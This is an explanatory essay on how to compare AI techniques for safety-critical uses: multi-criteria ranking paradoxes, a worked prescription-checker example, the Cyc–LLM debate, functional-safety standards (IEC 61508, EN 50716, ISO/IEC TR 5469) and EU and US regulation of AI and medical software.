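One could try to avoid weights by having each criterion rank the techniques, then comparing the techniques in pairs and letting the majority of criteria decide. Suppose three criteria give these invented rankings:

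| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of audit | Drug-pair table | Boosted trees | LLM |
| Few false alarms | Boosted trees | LLM | Drug-pair table |
| Use of doctors' notes | LLM | Drug-pair table | Boosted trees |

The table beats the boosted trees on two of the three criteria, the trees beat the LLM on two, and the LLM beats the table on two. Ranking them by a majority of criteria therefore produces a cycle in which no technique comes first. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

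Gordienko and colleagues looked for such circles in a benchmark that tests 23 language models on 57 subjects. They treated accuracy and measures of efficiency, such as speed, as voters. In 51 of the subjects, they found at least one set of three measures that produced a circle. Averaging each model's ranks avoids circles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. In one subject, Claude-3-Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama-2, a less accurate model. They found such reversals in 44 subjects. A hospital that used average ranks could therefore reverse its order of two checkers when a supplier offered a third, even if nobody wanted the third.

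The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable. His theorem is about voters, but it can also be applied to criteria. The conditions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), with criteria in place of voters:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always an order, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
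- **Weak Pareto:** if every criterion ranks A above B, so does the overall order.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion always decides the overall order whenever it prefers one option to another.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

With three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second and average ranks fail the fifth.

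Whether the theorem applies to criteria is disputed, mainly because of the first condition. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can't change how it ranks the options, so a method for weighing moral criteria needn't handle every possible ranking. Gordienko and colleagues likewise argue that measures of AI models behave systematically. Majority voting can't produce a circle if the number of criteria is odd and the options can be arranged along a line so that each criterion ranks one option highest and ranks those on each side of it lower the further away they are. Across all 57 subjects, the measures fitted this pattern in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures.

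The usual ranking of AI techniques, from rules to LLMs, could be such a line. In the invented example, the use of doctors' notes breaks the pattern because the boosted trees come last on it, although they are in the middle of the line. If the boosted trees made better use of notes than the table did, they would come first overall, followed by the LLM and then the table. Even then, giving every criterion one vote amounts to a choice of weights.

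The theorem covers only methods that use rankings, so another option is to grade the techniques on each criterion. If the grades had a shared meaning, so that "poor" was equally bad on every criterion, one could order the techniques by their middle grade, but establishing that shared meaning is hard. Numbers can also help, but only if they are comparable across criteria, as Amartya Sen showed for people's preferences. A hospital therefore has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed danger.

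### One prescription checker, two uses

Suppose the hospital tests the drug-pair table and the LLM on two kinds of danger. In one, the dangerous combination consists of two coded drugs. In the other, the patient is allergic to the new drug, but only the doctor's free-text notes mention it. For each kind, the test has 100 dangerous orders and 9,900 safe ones. All the numbers are invented:

| Danger | Checker | Dangerous orders missed | False alarms |
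|---|---|---|---|
| Coded drug pair | Table | 1 | 300 |
| Coded drug pair | LLM | 4 | 100 |
| Allergy in free text | Table | 95 | 20 |
| Allergy in free text | LLM | 10 | 500 |

If only misses count, the table is better for drug pairs and the LLM for allergies. Which has fewer misses overall depends on the mix. If a share q of all dangerous orders involves allergies in free text, the two miss equally many when

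1 + 94q = 4 + 6q

so q = 3/88, or about 3.4%. The LLM misses fewer if free-text allergies are more common than that.

To include false alarms, let k be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one dangerous order reaching a patient. If doctors act on every correct alert, the total cost is

k × (dangerous orders missed) + (false alarms)

If a missed danger counts as k false alarms, the weighted error for drug pairs is k + 300 for the table and 4k + 100 for the LLM, so the table is better when k is above about 67. It is easy to believe that missing a fatal interaction is worse than 67 false alarms, but not that missing one that causes a mild headache is. For allergies, the LLM is better when k is above about 5.6. Few people would consider six false alarms as bad as a serious allergic reaction, so the order for allergies is much more secure.

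Doctors also ignore some correct alerts. If they ignore 10% of those from either checker, 10.9 of the 100 dangerous drug pairs reach patients with the table (the one it missed plus 10% of the other 99), compared with 13.6 with the LLM. But the table raises three times as many false alarms, so doctors may come to trust it less. If they ignore 20% of its correct alerts and still ignore 10% of the LLM's, 20.8 dangerous pairs reach patients with the table. Fewer dangerous pairs then reach patients with the LLM, which also raises fewer false alarms, so no value of k puts the table first. With the LLM's rate still at 10%, the same number of dangerous pairs reach patients with either checker when doctors ignore about 12.7% of the table's correct alerts.

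The order for allergies is hard to reverse in this way. Even if doctors acted on every alert from the table, they would have to ignore more than 94% of the LLM's correct alerts before more patients came to harm with the LLM than with the table.

False alarms count here only for the time they waste. They also reduce doctors' trust, but the resulting harm is already counted in the dangerous orders that reach patients, so a separate score would count it twice.

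### Sixteen requirements for trustworthy AI

The choice of criteria can matter as much as the weights. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) compared LLMs with Cyc, a rule-based system. Douglas Lenat and his team had been building Cyc for four decades. They had put in about 2,000 person-years and written tens of millions of statements by hand, most of them rules of thumb such as "animals have heads". Lenat's co-author, Gary Marcus, is a cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of LLMs.

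Lenat, who created Cyc, and Marcus list 16 abilities that a general AI should have if people are to trust it where mistakes have serious consequences. Ten concern reasoning, such as deduction, analogy and coping with exceptions. The other six are explaining answers, understanding what other people know and want, following explicit ethical principles, speed, language and perception, and broad knowledge. Cyc's greatest strength is explanation, because it can show every step of an argument and the source of every rule it used. Lenat and Marcus judged that the LLMs of 2023 struggled with most of these abilities. But they conceded that Cyc was often too slow, that its knowledge was often too narrow and that ChatGPT was better at conversation. Cyc therefore did not match or beat LLMs on every ability.

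They did not score ChatGPT and Cyc or give them a common test. In one of their examples, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. They did not report Cyc's answers to the same questions.

Suppose a reader nevertheless gave a point for each requirement, with speed, language and knowledge going to the LLM and everything else to Cyc. Cyc would win 13 to 3. If the reader merged the ten kinds of reasoning into one requirement, Cyc would win only 4 to 3. If the reader also divided language into understanding, writing and translating, the LLM would win 5 to 4. The result changes because dividing a criterion into several gives it more weight, and merging several into one gives them less.

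The list also leaves out much of what matters for safety, such as error rates and how useful a system would be to a criminal. Lenat and Marcus note that calculators lack almost all 16 abilities, yet people know what to trust them with. A drug-pair table also lacks most of them, so the list would put one of the simplest expert systems near the bottom. Some of the abilities can make a system more dangerous. Lenat and Marcus describe planning as a combination of them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on planning.

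A complete explanation doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Most of Cyc's rules are true only by default, and its arguments can be a hundred steps long. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all hundred steps are right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Cyc reduces this problem by comparing arguments for and against an answer. It also stops using reasoning methods that take too long. Lenat's team had switched off its general theorem prover about ten years earlier, after more than a million queries in a row had timed out.

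Lenat and Marcus argued that a trustworthy general AI would need both rules and LLMs. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistical analysis found possible links between genetic mutations and diseases, and Cyc then searched for a chain of causes that could explain each one. Such a chain often predicted something else about the patient, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level, which researchers could check in the data.

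Lenat died in August 2023, a month after finishing the paper, and later assessments of Cyc have been harsher. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts its cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that it achieved general intelligence, though the company's secrecy makes that judgement hard to test. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat had expected Cyc to start learning by reading ordinary text once it had enough handwritten knowledge, but it never did. But Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, write that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc persists.

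LLMs have become much better at multi-step reasoning since 2023, so the paper's examples from that year are weak evidence about current models. Its criticism of their explanations remains more relevant, since OpenAI reported in 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. A new comparison would need separate results for reasoning and explanation, because a combined score could rise even if one of them got worse.

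### A procedure for comparing techniques

The following steps make it harder for labels, weights or a convenient list of criteria to decide the result unnoticed.

1. **Fix the use.** "Warning doctors about dangerous drug pairs on a cardiac ward" is specific enough to test, while "healthcare" is not. The description should include the staff, the available data and what happens after an alert.

2. **List the hazards.** It is best to do this before looking at the candidates' strengths, so that the list doesn't favour one of them. Past failures, such as the missing data in MiDAS, are a good source.

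3. **Compare realistic alternatives, including no AI.** According to EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, calls for considering methods that are not automated. In the allergy example, a nurse could copy allergies from the notes into a coded field, where a simple rule would find them. The hospital could also use the table for drug pairs and the LLM only for allergies. Each option should have the safeguards it would have in practice.

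4. **Report each criterion separately.** Misses per 100 dangerous orders are more useful than a grade. The Government Analysis Function advises that experts who assess how well the options perform should not express preferences in that role. At this stage, the hospital can drop any option that fails a minimum standard or that another option dominates, provided the criteria include cost.

5. **Test the order against other weights.** The report should state where the order changes, for instance that the table is better for drug pairs only if a missed danger is worse than 67 false alarms and doctors act on every correct alert. If reasonable people would choose values on both sides of that point, the hospital should leave the two checkers unranked for that use.

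## How engineering standards treat AI techniques

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. In a chemical plant, this equipment might be a pressure sensor, a program that compares the reading with a limit, and a valve that releases the pressure. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Higher levels allow fewer failures. To meet SIL 1, equipment that rarely has to act must fail fewer than one in ten times it is needed. The limit is one in 100 for SIL 2, one in 1,000 for SIL 3 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4.

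Tests alone can rarely show that software meets the higher levels. By the 3/p rule, showing SIL 4 would take about 30,000 uses without a failure, which would take 30,000 years for a valve that has to open once a year. IEC (2000), an overview of techniques that accompanies the standard, applies similar arithmetic to reusing software with a good service record. Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence takes 690,000 failure-free uses, and even then a service record is rarely enough by itself.

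Standards therefore also cover how engineers build the software, including any use of AI techniques. Some restrict AI by name, while others consider whether engineers have methods to verify a particular component, or what part it plays in the system.

### What IEC 61508-3 says about AI

The software part of the standard, IEC 61508-3, consists largely of rules and tables for choosing techniques. In the text that IEC (1997) prepared for the first edition, each technique has one of four grades at each SIL: highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation for or against, and "positively not recommended". If everything else is equal, a highly recommended technique should prevent or control faults better than a recommended one. This ranking depends on that condition and can change from one SIL to the next. IEC (1997) also warns that no formula for combining techniques would be right for every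 application, because too many factors affect the result.

The table for software architecture lists AI as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The technique has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 or 4. The 2010 edition kept these grades, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a post by an engineer at the chip manufacturer Analog Devices. "Not recommended" is not a ban, but engineers who use the technique should record their reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

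The entry covers only fault correction, although the post summarises it as advice against using AI above SIL 1. IEC describes fault correction as a program that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance while the main system is running. Such a program might take its rules directly from the system's specification, so that engineers could check them against it. One of the two works listed as further reading is a 1989 textbook on expert systems. The entry therefore seems to have been written about rule-based programs. If so, one of the best-known restrictions on AI in safety engineering originally applied to the technique that people now usually call the safest.

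The table gives no reason for the grades, but nearby entries may help explain them. The next row has the same grades and covers dynamic reconfiguration, which moves a system's tasks to other hardware after a failure and doesn't require AI. Both techniques change what a system does while it is running, so engineers may be unable to examine every arrangement in advance.

The table also recommends a "safety bag" at SIL 2 to 4. This is an independent computer that monitors the main one and keeps it out of dangerous states. The only work the IEC cites on safety bags is a conference paper about using AI techniques to improve software safety. The citation suggests that the committee objected less to AI that checks a system than to AI that repairs one, though it is not an endorsement of AI.

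The meaning of "artificial intelligence" has also changed since the committee wrote the entry. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) traces it from automated logic and expert systems to neural networks and, since the release of ChatGPT, often to LLMs alone. An engineer who looks up the term today will probably apply a grade from the 1990s to a technique the committee was not considering.

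The fault-correction entry in IEC 61508-3 has not kept AI out of practice either. The engineer at Analog Devices found no mention of AI in ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, and concluded that carmakers should in theory fall back on IEC 61508. Yet he saw AI widely used in new cars. Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, describes the entry as under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3.

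### The rail standard and its draft amendment

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, has a broader entry, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", among the software architecture techniques in its Table A.3. The standard makes no recommendation for or against these techniques at Basic Integrity, the category below SIL 1, but is stricter at higher integrity levels.

In April 2026 CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, circulated a draft amendment, *Railway Applications* (CENELEC, 2026). The draft keeps the restriction on AI because the committee found no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying machine learning in safety-critical work such as rail. It adds guidance because users had misunderstood the restriction's scope and the committee wanted to encourage them to explore AI where this is safe.

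The main clarification is that Table A.3 covers the architecture of software that runs on the railway. It does not directly apply to the tools that engineers use to write source code, prepare data or support development. The standard sorts such tools into three classes, and AI can be part of any of them:

- **T1** tools, such as text editors, cannot affect the finished program.
- **T2** tools help with testing, so a fault in one can hide an error but not create one.
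- **T3** tools, such as compilers, produce something that ends up in the finished program.

An LLM that generates test cases would therefore be a T2 tool, and one that writes source code would be a T3 tool. A railway company could use either under the ordinary rules for tools, even though Table A.3 discourages using an LLM to control the signals.

The draft also addresses the problem that suppliers of cloud-based tools can change the model. Engineers should record the versions of any models and data the tool relies on, and make sure they can reproduce its results years later, for example by keeping a local copy. For a rented LLM, this could mean asking the supplier to keep an old version available.

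For software that runs on the railway, the committee lists four difficulties that it is not confident anyone can solve with existing techniques or those now under development:

- The training data must cover enough cases that an unfamiliar one is sufficiently unlikely.
- Engineers cannot see or analyse the structure of the trained software, so they don't know how much of it their tests have covered.
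- They have to find out whether the software has learned the right function, including for cases that nobody defined beforehand.
- Small changes to an input can mislead the software, which may have learned correlations instead of causes.

The first difficulty is hard to avoid because, as the draft notes, machine learning is useful where engineers have no complete specification.

The second claim is true of large neural networks but not of everything called machine learning. Anyone can see the structure of the surgical-ward regression, and Katz and colleagues proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks by analysing the networks' structure. A single entry for all of machine learning therefore treats a five-input formula the same way as a network with billions of weights.

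CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to comment on the draft. The standard's catalogue entry lists 25 April 2027 as the publication date, and the draft may still change before then.

### The grid in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 takes a different approach in Clause 6. It offers an example of a grid in which one axis is the technology's class and the other is how engineers use it. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition, whose text is identical to the international one, defines the classes by what engineers can establish:

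- **Class I:** they can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the necessary assurance.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known methods can fill the gap.

The other axis has six usage levels. The table combines both axes:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
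|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | Part of that system but unable to make such decisions, for example in diagnostics | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B1 | Used only in development, to produce a function that can decide automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
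| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the resulting function | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

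Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose an AI program does not act on the relief valve but adjusts the reactor to produce more, and the pressure now reaches the limit once a year instead of once a decade. If the valve fails on one in 50 of these occasions, the program has increased the expected frequency of an unprotected overpressure from once every 500 years to once every 50.

At level D, engineers have isolated the AI, for instance in a sandbox, so that it can't interfere. Its class then makes no difference, and it may even keep learning during operation. At every other level, the AI may learn only during development.

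### One technique in several classes

A class is not a property of a technique alone. It depends on which safety properties an application needs and whether anyone knows how to establish them. Suppose an engineer at the plant designs an alarm that sounds when

(pressure in bar) + 0.1 × (temperature in °C) > 40

The engineer can explain the 0.1 and the 40, and colleagues can review them. Clause 8 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives simple linear functions with hand-set numbers as an example of Class I.

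A learned linear function might also qualify for Class I, because the same clause allows this for learned models if engineers extract the numbers, check them and confirm them as sound engineering knowledge. The numbers in the surgical-ward regression would be easy to extract but harder to confirm, because the weight for opioids may partly reflect the effect of bigger operations. The regression could therefore end up in Class II, although it is as simple as the alarm.

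The technical report does not classify the ACAS Xu networks or any LLM, so the following placements are only one reading of its definitions. An ACAS Xu network seems to belong in Class II. Ordinary code review would reveal little about its weights, but engineers can check it in other ways, such as proving properties of its advice and comparing it with the original lookup table. Before researchers developed programs like Reluplex to verify such networks, the same network would have been closer to Class III, so its class could have improved without any change to the network itself.

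An LLM that reads operators' notes and decides whether to shut down the reactor would be at level A1 and in Class III, because nobody has fully specified how to read such notes. If the same LLM only wrote shift reports on a computer with no connection to the plant's safety system, and nobody used the reports for safety decisions, it would be at level D.

A harder case is an LLM that writes the source code for the shutdown program. This is level B1, because the finished program acts automatically. If the engineers needed to trust the LLM itself, it would be in Class III, and the grid would give them no way to proceed. But they could treat the code as a draft, reviewing every line and testing it as they would a colleague's work. They would then need to establish properties of the code rather than of the LLM, and existing methods can do that, so Class II seems more reasonable. An LLM's class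 can therefore depend on the job it is used for.

A single component can have parts in different classes. The C++ libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary software and can be Class I, while the trained network that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III. An engineer who classifies the component as a whole could overlook the parts that existing standards already cover.

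### Weaknesses of the grid

The grid shows where additional requirements are necessary but not what they are. The five Class II entries from A1 to C have the same wording, so it does not show how much more evidence an automatic shutdown needs than a diagnostic aid. For each application, engineers have to choose the desired properties, find methods relevant to them and set criteria for accepting the results. Two competent teams could do this differently, and one might classify a network as Class II while the other classifies it as Class III.

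Ladkin's more basic objection is that the technical report does not describe some real systems. He reads it as treating AI as a store of knowledge that a conventional program consults to get, for example, a prediction. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight controls, meant to let the pilot fly normally even if some control surfaces stopped working. In that aircraft, the output was a set of commands to the controls, and the sensors fed back the effects of those commands.

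Part of this objection may depend on which wording is used. Ladkin quotes a passage about an algorithm that draws on a model, whereas the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes a model that computes its output from parameters and inputs, which fits the aircraft better. But the grid itself does not fit such an aircraft, because a controller that keeps learning in flight would be at level A1, where the grid covers only learning during development.

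Ladkin criticizes the technical report for leaving some existing designs out of its description of AI, but he does not reject the usual order of techniques. He writes that standard verification methods mostly work for symbolic AI, such as expert systems, but not for machine learning. He also notes that engineers still dispute the use of statistical evidence for safety software.

The technical report contains only non-binding guidance. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would turn the guidance into preliminary requirements. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, reports that ISO and IEC approved the successor's development in September 2023 and planned to publish it in 2026.

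### Classification by the human's role

A third approach is to look at how people and AI divide the work. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition reproduces a scale of automation from another standard, ISO/IEC 22989. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At higher levels, the system assists the person, then automates some functions, then performs a task by itself while someone is ready to take over. Near the top, it completes its whole mission without help, and at the highest level it can also change its own goals or area of operation. An expert system or an LLM could be at any level except perhaps the highest, which few rule-based programs could reach.

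The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications into three broad levels. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 the two work as a team, and at level 3 the AI acts largely on its own. If an ACAS Xu network only suggested turns to a remote pilot, it would probably be at level 1. If it steered the aircraft without anyone's approval, level 3 would fit better. The network's weights and the proofs about it would be the same in both cases, but at level 3 no pilot would be there to reject a bad turn.

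This approach accounts for much of the risk that a ranking of techniques misses, but it can overstate how well people work as safeguards. The technical report gives the example of a car that slows down because of black ice. The driver supervising it can't see the ice, doesn't understand why the car has slowed down, and adds a danger by taking over. Pharmacists and doctors who override most of their alerts pose a similar problem, so a system that only assists people is not automatically low-risk.

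Engineers also can't tell from the human's role whether they can verify the AI. A doctor has the same role when taking advice from a drug-pair table as from an LLM, but a hospital can check only the table completely. The grid in TR 5469 has the advantage of covering both how the AI is used and whether engineers can verify it, although its usage levels mainly describe the AI's connection to the safety function rather than the people who supervise it.

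### Names or grids?

Restricting techniques by name has practical advantages. An engineer can find "machine learning" in Table A.3 in a minute, and the supplier and the assessor will seldom disagree about whether a neural network counts. A company under pressure to finish a project also can't avoid the restriction by classifying its network optimistically. With the grid, it could try to present a few successful tests as the additional methods that Class II requires, and the assessor would need enough expertise to object.

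When a standard lists techniques by name, an entry can cover the wrong ones. IEC's entry apparently began with rule-based programs, and engineers now apply it to deep learning. CENELEC's entry includes both tiny regressions and very large networks. Committees can update a list, but the review of IEC 61508-3 and the rail amendment both take years, while a new kind of LLM can appear in months. The grid goes out of date more slowly because its classes refer to known methods in general, so a new proof technique can change a network's class without a new edition.

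In practice, the two approaches differ less than they appear to. Engineers who choose a technique graded "not recommended" must justify their choice to an assessor, and they can use the grid to structure that justification. A plant could treat a technique's name as a warning that a component needs a closer look, then use the grid to decide what evidence to demand.

Neither approach relies on accident rates for different techniques. CENELEC kept its restriction because there were no accepted verification standards, and a component is in Class III because engineers lack methods for demonstrating its safety. These are good reasons for caution, but the difficulty of demonstrating safety doesn't show how much harm each technique causes.

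Caution can also cause harm that no standard records. IET notes that AI may detect serious threats that were previously undetectable, and may decide more reliably than people where human judgement is error-prone. When a machine is already behind a physical guard, this benefit may well outweigh an occasional wrong decision. If a standard restricts an AI technique by name and this keeps a detector out of a factory, investigators of a later accident may never learn that the detector could have prevented it.

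## How laws and public bodies treat AI techniques

Lawmakers, like standards committees, can name AI techniques or look at how people use a system. The choice matters more in law, because a law's duties don't apply to a program outside its definition, however much harm the program can do. The European Union began with a list of techniques but dropped it during negotiations.

### The EU's list of techniques

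In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a single law on AI for the whole EU. The proposal defined an AI system as software that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions and that its developers built with at least one technique from an annex. The annex had three entries:

- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems
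- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

The list did not rank the techniques. Expert systems and deep networks both counted as AI, and the legal duties for each system depended on how it was used. The main objection was that the list was too broad, since its third entry could have covered a spreadsheet that fits a trend line. In December 2022 the national governments removed the annex from their version and kept only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The European Parliament preferred a definition that named no techniques, and the final Act, in force since August 2024, uses a definition of that kind.

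Under the final definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It may keep learning after deployment but doesn't have to. Recital 12, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the law, still names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as ways to achieve inference. It also excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

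### Which rule-based programs count as AI?

The July text of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February 2025, counts expert systems as AI, even though people write all their rules and the exclusion therefore seems to cover them. The reason given is that expert systems draw conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded. One example is early expert systems for medical diagnosis, a description that fits MYCIN. The guidelines do exclude "basic data processing", such as a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month.

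The drug-pair table is a search of that kind, so it probably isn't AI under the Act, while a program that chains rules about symptoms probably is. Even the guidelines leave the boundary unclear. The Commission lists search methods among the techniques that count as AI, but excludes a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a handwritten formula. It also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the expert systems it counts as AI.

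The guidelines are also unclear about simple machine learning. They exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Read broadly, this could exclude regressions themselves, including the surgical-ward model. It could also exclude only software that makes such calculations faster, in which case a regression that learns from patients' records would count as ordinary supervised learning. This matters because banks have long used logistic regression to score loan applicants, and the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk.

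The definition can also put two programs that do the same thing in different categories. The three CORELS rules for predicting arrests would count as rules that a person defined if a criminologist wrote them from experience, but as machine learning if an algorithm found them in court records, even though the risk to defendants would be the same.

The European Commission warns against applying the definition of an AI system mechanically and gives no complete list of what it includes or excludes. *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* describes the guidelines as non-binding and open to revision. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

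### Tiers by use

Once a system counts as AI, its duties depend mostly on its use. The EU amended the timetable in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The main dates are now these:

| Category | Examples | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring | Ban | 2 February 2025, with two further bans from 2 December 2026 |
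| High-risk uses | Hiring, education, credit assessment, public benefits | Risk management, logging, human oversight and other duties | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk products | AI safety components in products under existing EU safety law | Largely the same duties | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | People must be able to tell that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |

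As an exception to the last row, suppliers whose systems generate synthetic text, images or sound and were on the market before August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to mark that output as artificial, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The scope of the high-risk category is still being worked out. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on it, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

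The Commission expects the Act to impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems. An LLM that suggests names for a hospital's newsletter is in this group, even though LLMs are usually ranked among the most dangerous techniques.

### Testing the definition on a benefits program

Suppose a government pays people €500 a month and takes back 50 cents for every euro they earn above €100. A short program calculates

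payment = 500 − 0.5 × (earnings − 100)

and pays nothing if the result is negative. Someone who earns €600 receives €250. The program reads earnings from the tax office and changes payments without asking an official.

This program meets most of the definition. It runs on a machine, produces decisions that affect people, and has some autonomy because nobody approves each result. But it does not infer anything, because officials fixed every step in advance. The Act therefore does not cover it, and the government has no duties under the Act for this program, however many people it pays. The Act probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging either, for the same reason.

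Now suppose the agency trains a small decision tree to flag claims likely to contain mistakes, and an officer checks each one before the agency acts on it. The tree is machine learning, and the Act's high-risk uses include AI that public authorities use to assess, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. From December 2027 the agency would probably have to manage the tree's risks, keep logs and assess its effects on fundamental rights. It would have none of these duties for the formula that stops payments automatically, even though a mistake in the formula would affect everyone at once.

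A third version would be hard to classify. If the agency encoded several hundred provisions of social security law and had software combine them to work out who counts as a dependant, the software would resemble an expert system. But a lawyer could equally describe it as a long list of rules that people defined.

Other laws cover some of what the Act leaves unregulated. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, whether the computer uses the benefits formula or a neural network. A drug-pair table can also be regulated even though it isn't AI. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by Philips and the French trade association Snitem that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions.

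### A threshold for general-purpose models

Sorting AI systems into tiers by use assumes that each system has a particular use, and the 2021 proposal barely dealt with models that have none. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These duties have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

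Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The developer must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and evaluate it, including with simulated attacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

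One can estimate the number of operations before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × (weights used per token) × (training tokens)

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Processing the token takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and adjusting the weights takes about four more. Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each token and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. That gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under half the threshold. If it had used all its weights for every token, the total would have been about 5.1 × 10²⁵, five times the threshold.

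The threshold therefore separates models by technique, or at least by the scale at which a technique is used. A developer can calculate whether a model crosses it without waiting to see how customers use the model, but the threshold is only a rough proxy for capability. It leaves out the computing power a model uses when it runs, and a small model can gain much of a larger one's ability by learning from its outputs.

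### US medical software: can the doctor check the reasons?

In the United States, software that supports medical decisions can be a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software that meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
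2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

None of the conditions mentions a technique. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets them. To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that suppliers identify the software's purpose, its users and the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, and on what data. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the individual patient and note any that are missing. The agency expects this however complex the software is, and even if its workings are a trade secret.

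The guidance lists drug-interaction alerts from prescription checkers as exempt if they meet the fourth condition. Its examples include a warning that a patient with asthma shouldn't receive a non-selective beta-blocker. A checker that uses a table of drug pairs can easily meet this condition by showing the doctor the two drugs and the source of the warning.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's guidance, includes the FDA's example of software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The FDA counts the software as a device because the doctor can't tell which inputs it used, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the advice.

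The next example uses no trained model, but it isn't exempt either, for much the same reason. The software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks treatments for depression, but it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. A similar search for cancer drugs, described elsewhere in the guidance, does both and is exempt. Both searches use the same kind of technique, so the legal difference is how well a doctor can check the result.

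An LLM that reads doctors' notes might meet the condition if its warning quoted the sentence about asthma and linked to the drug's approved label. The doctor could then confirm the danger without knowing how the LLM found it. If the LLM missed a danger, the doctor would have no recommendation to review. The deep network that uses a patient's entire record would have more trouble meeting the condition, since its score may depend on thousands of entries and come with no source to consult.

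Auditability determines whether software is legally a medical device only if the software meets the other three conditions. A two-line rule that detects an irregular heartbeat is a device because its input is an ECG trace. Software that makes recommendations to patients is also a device, however simple it is.

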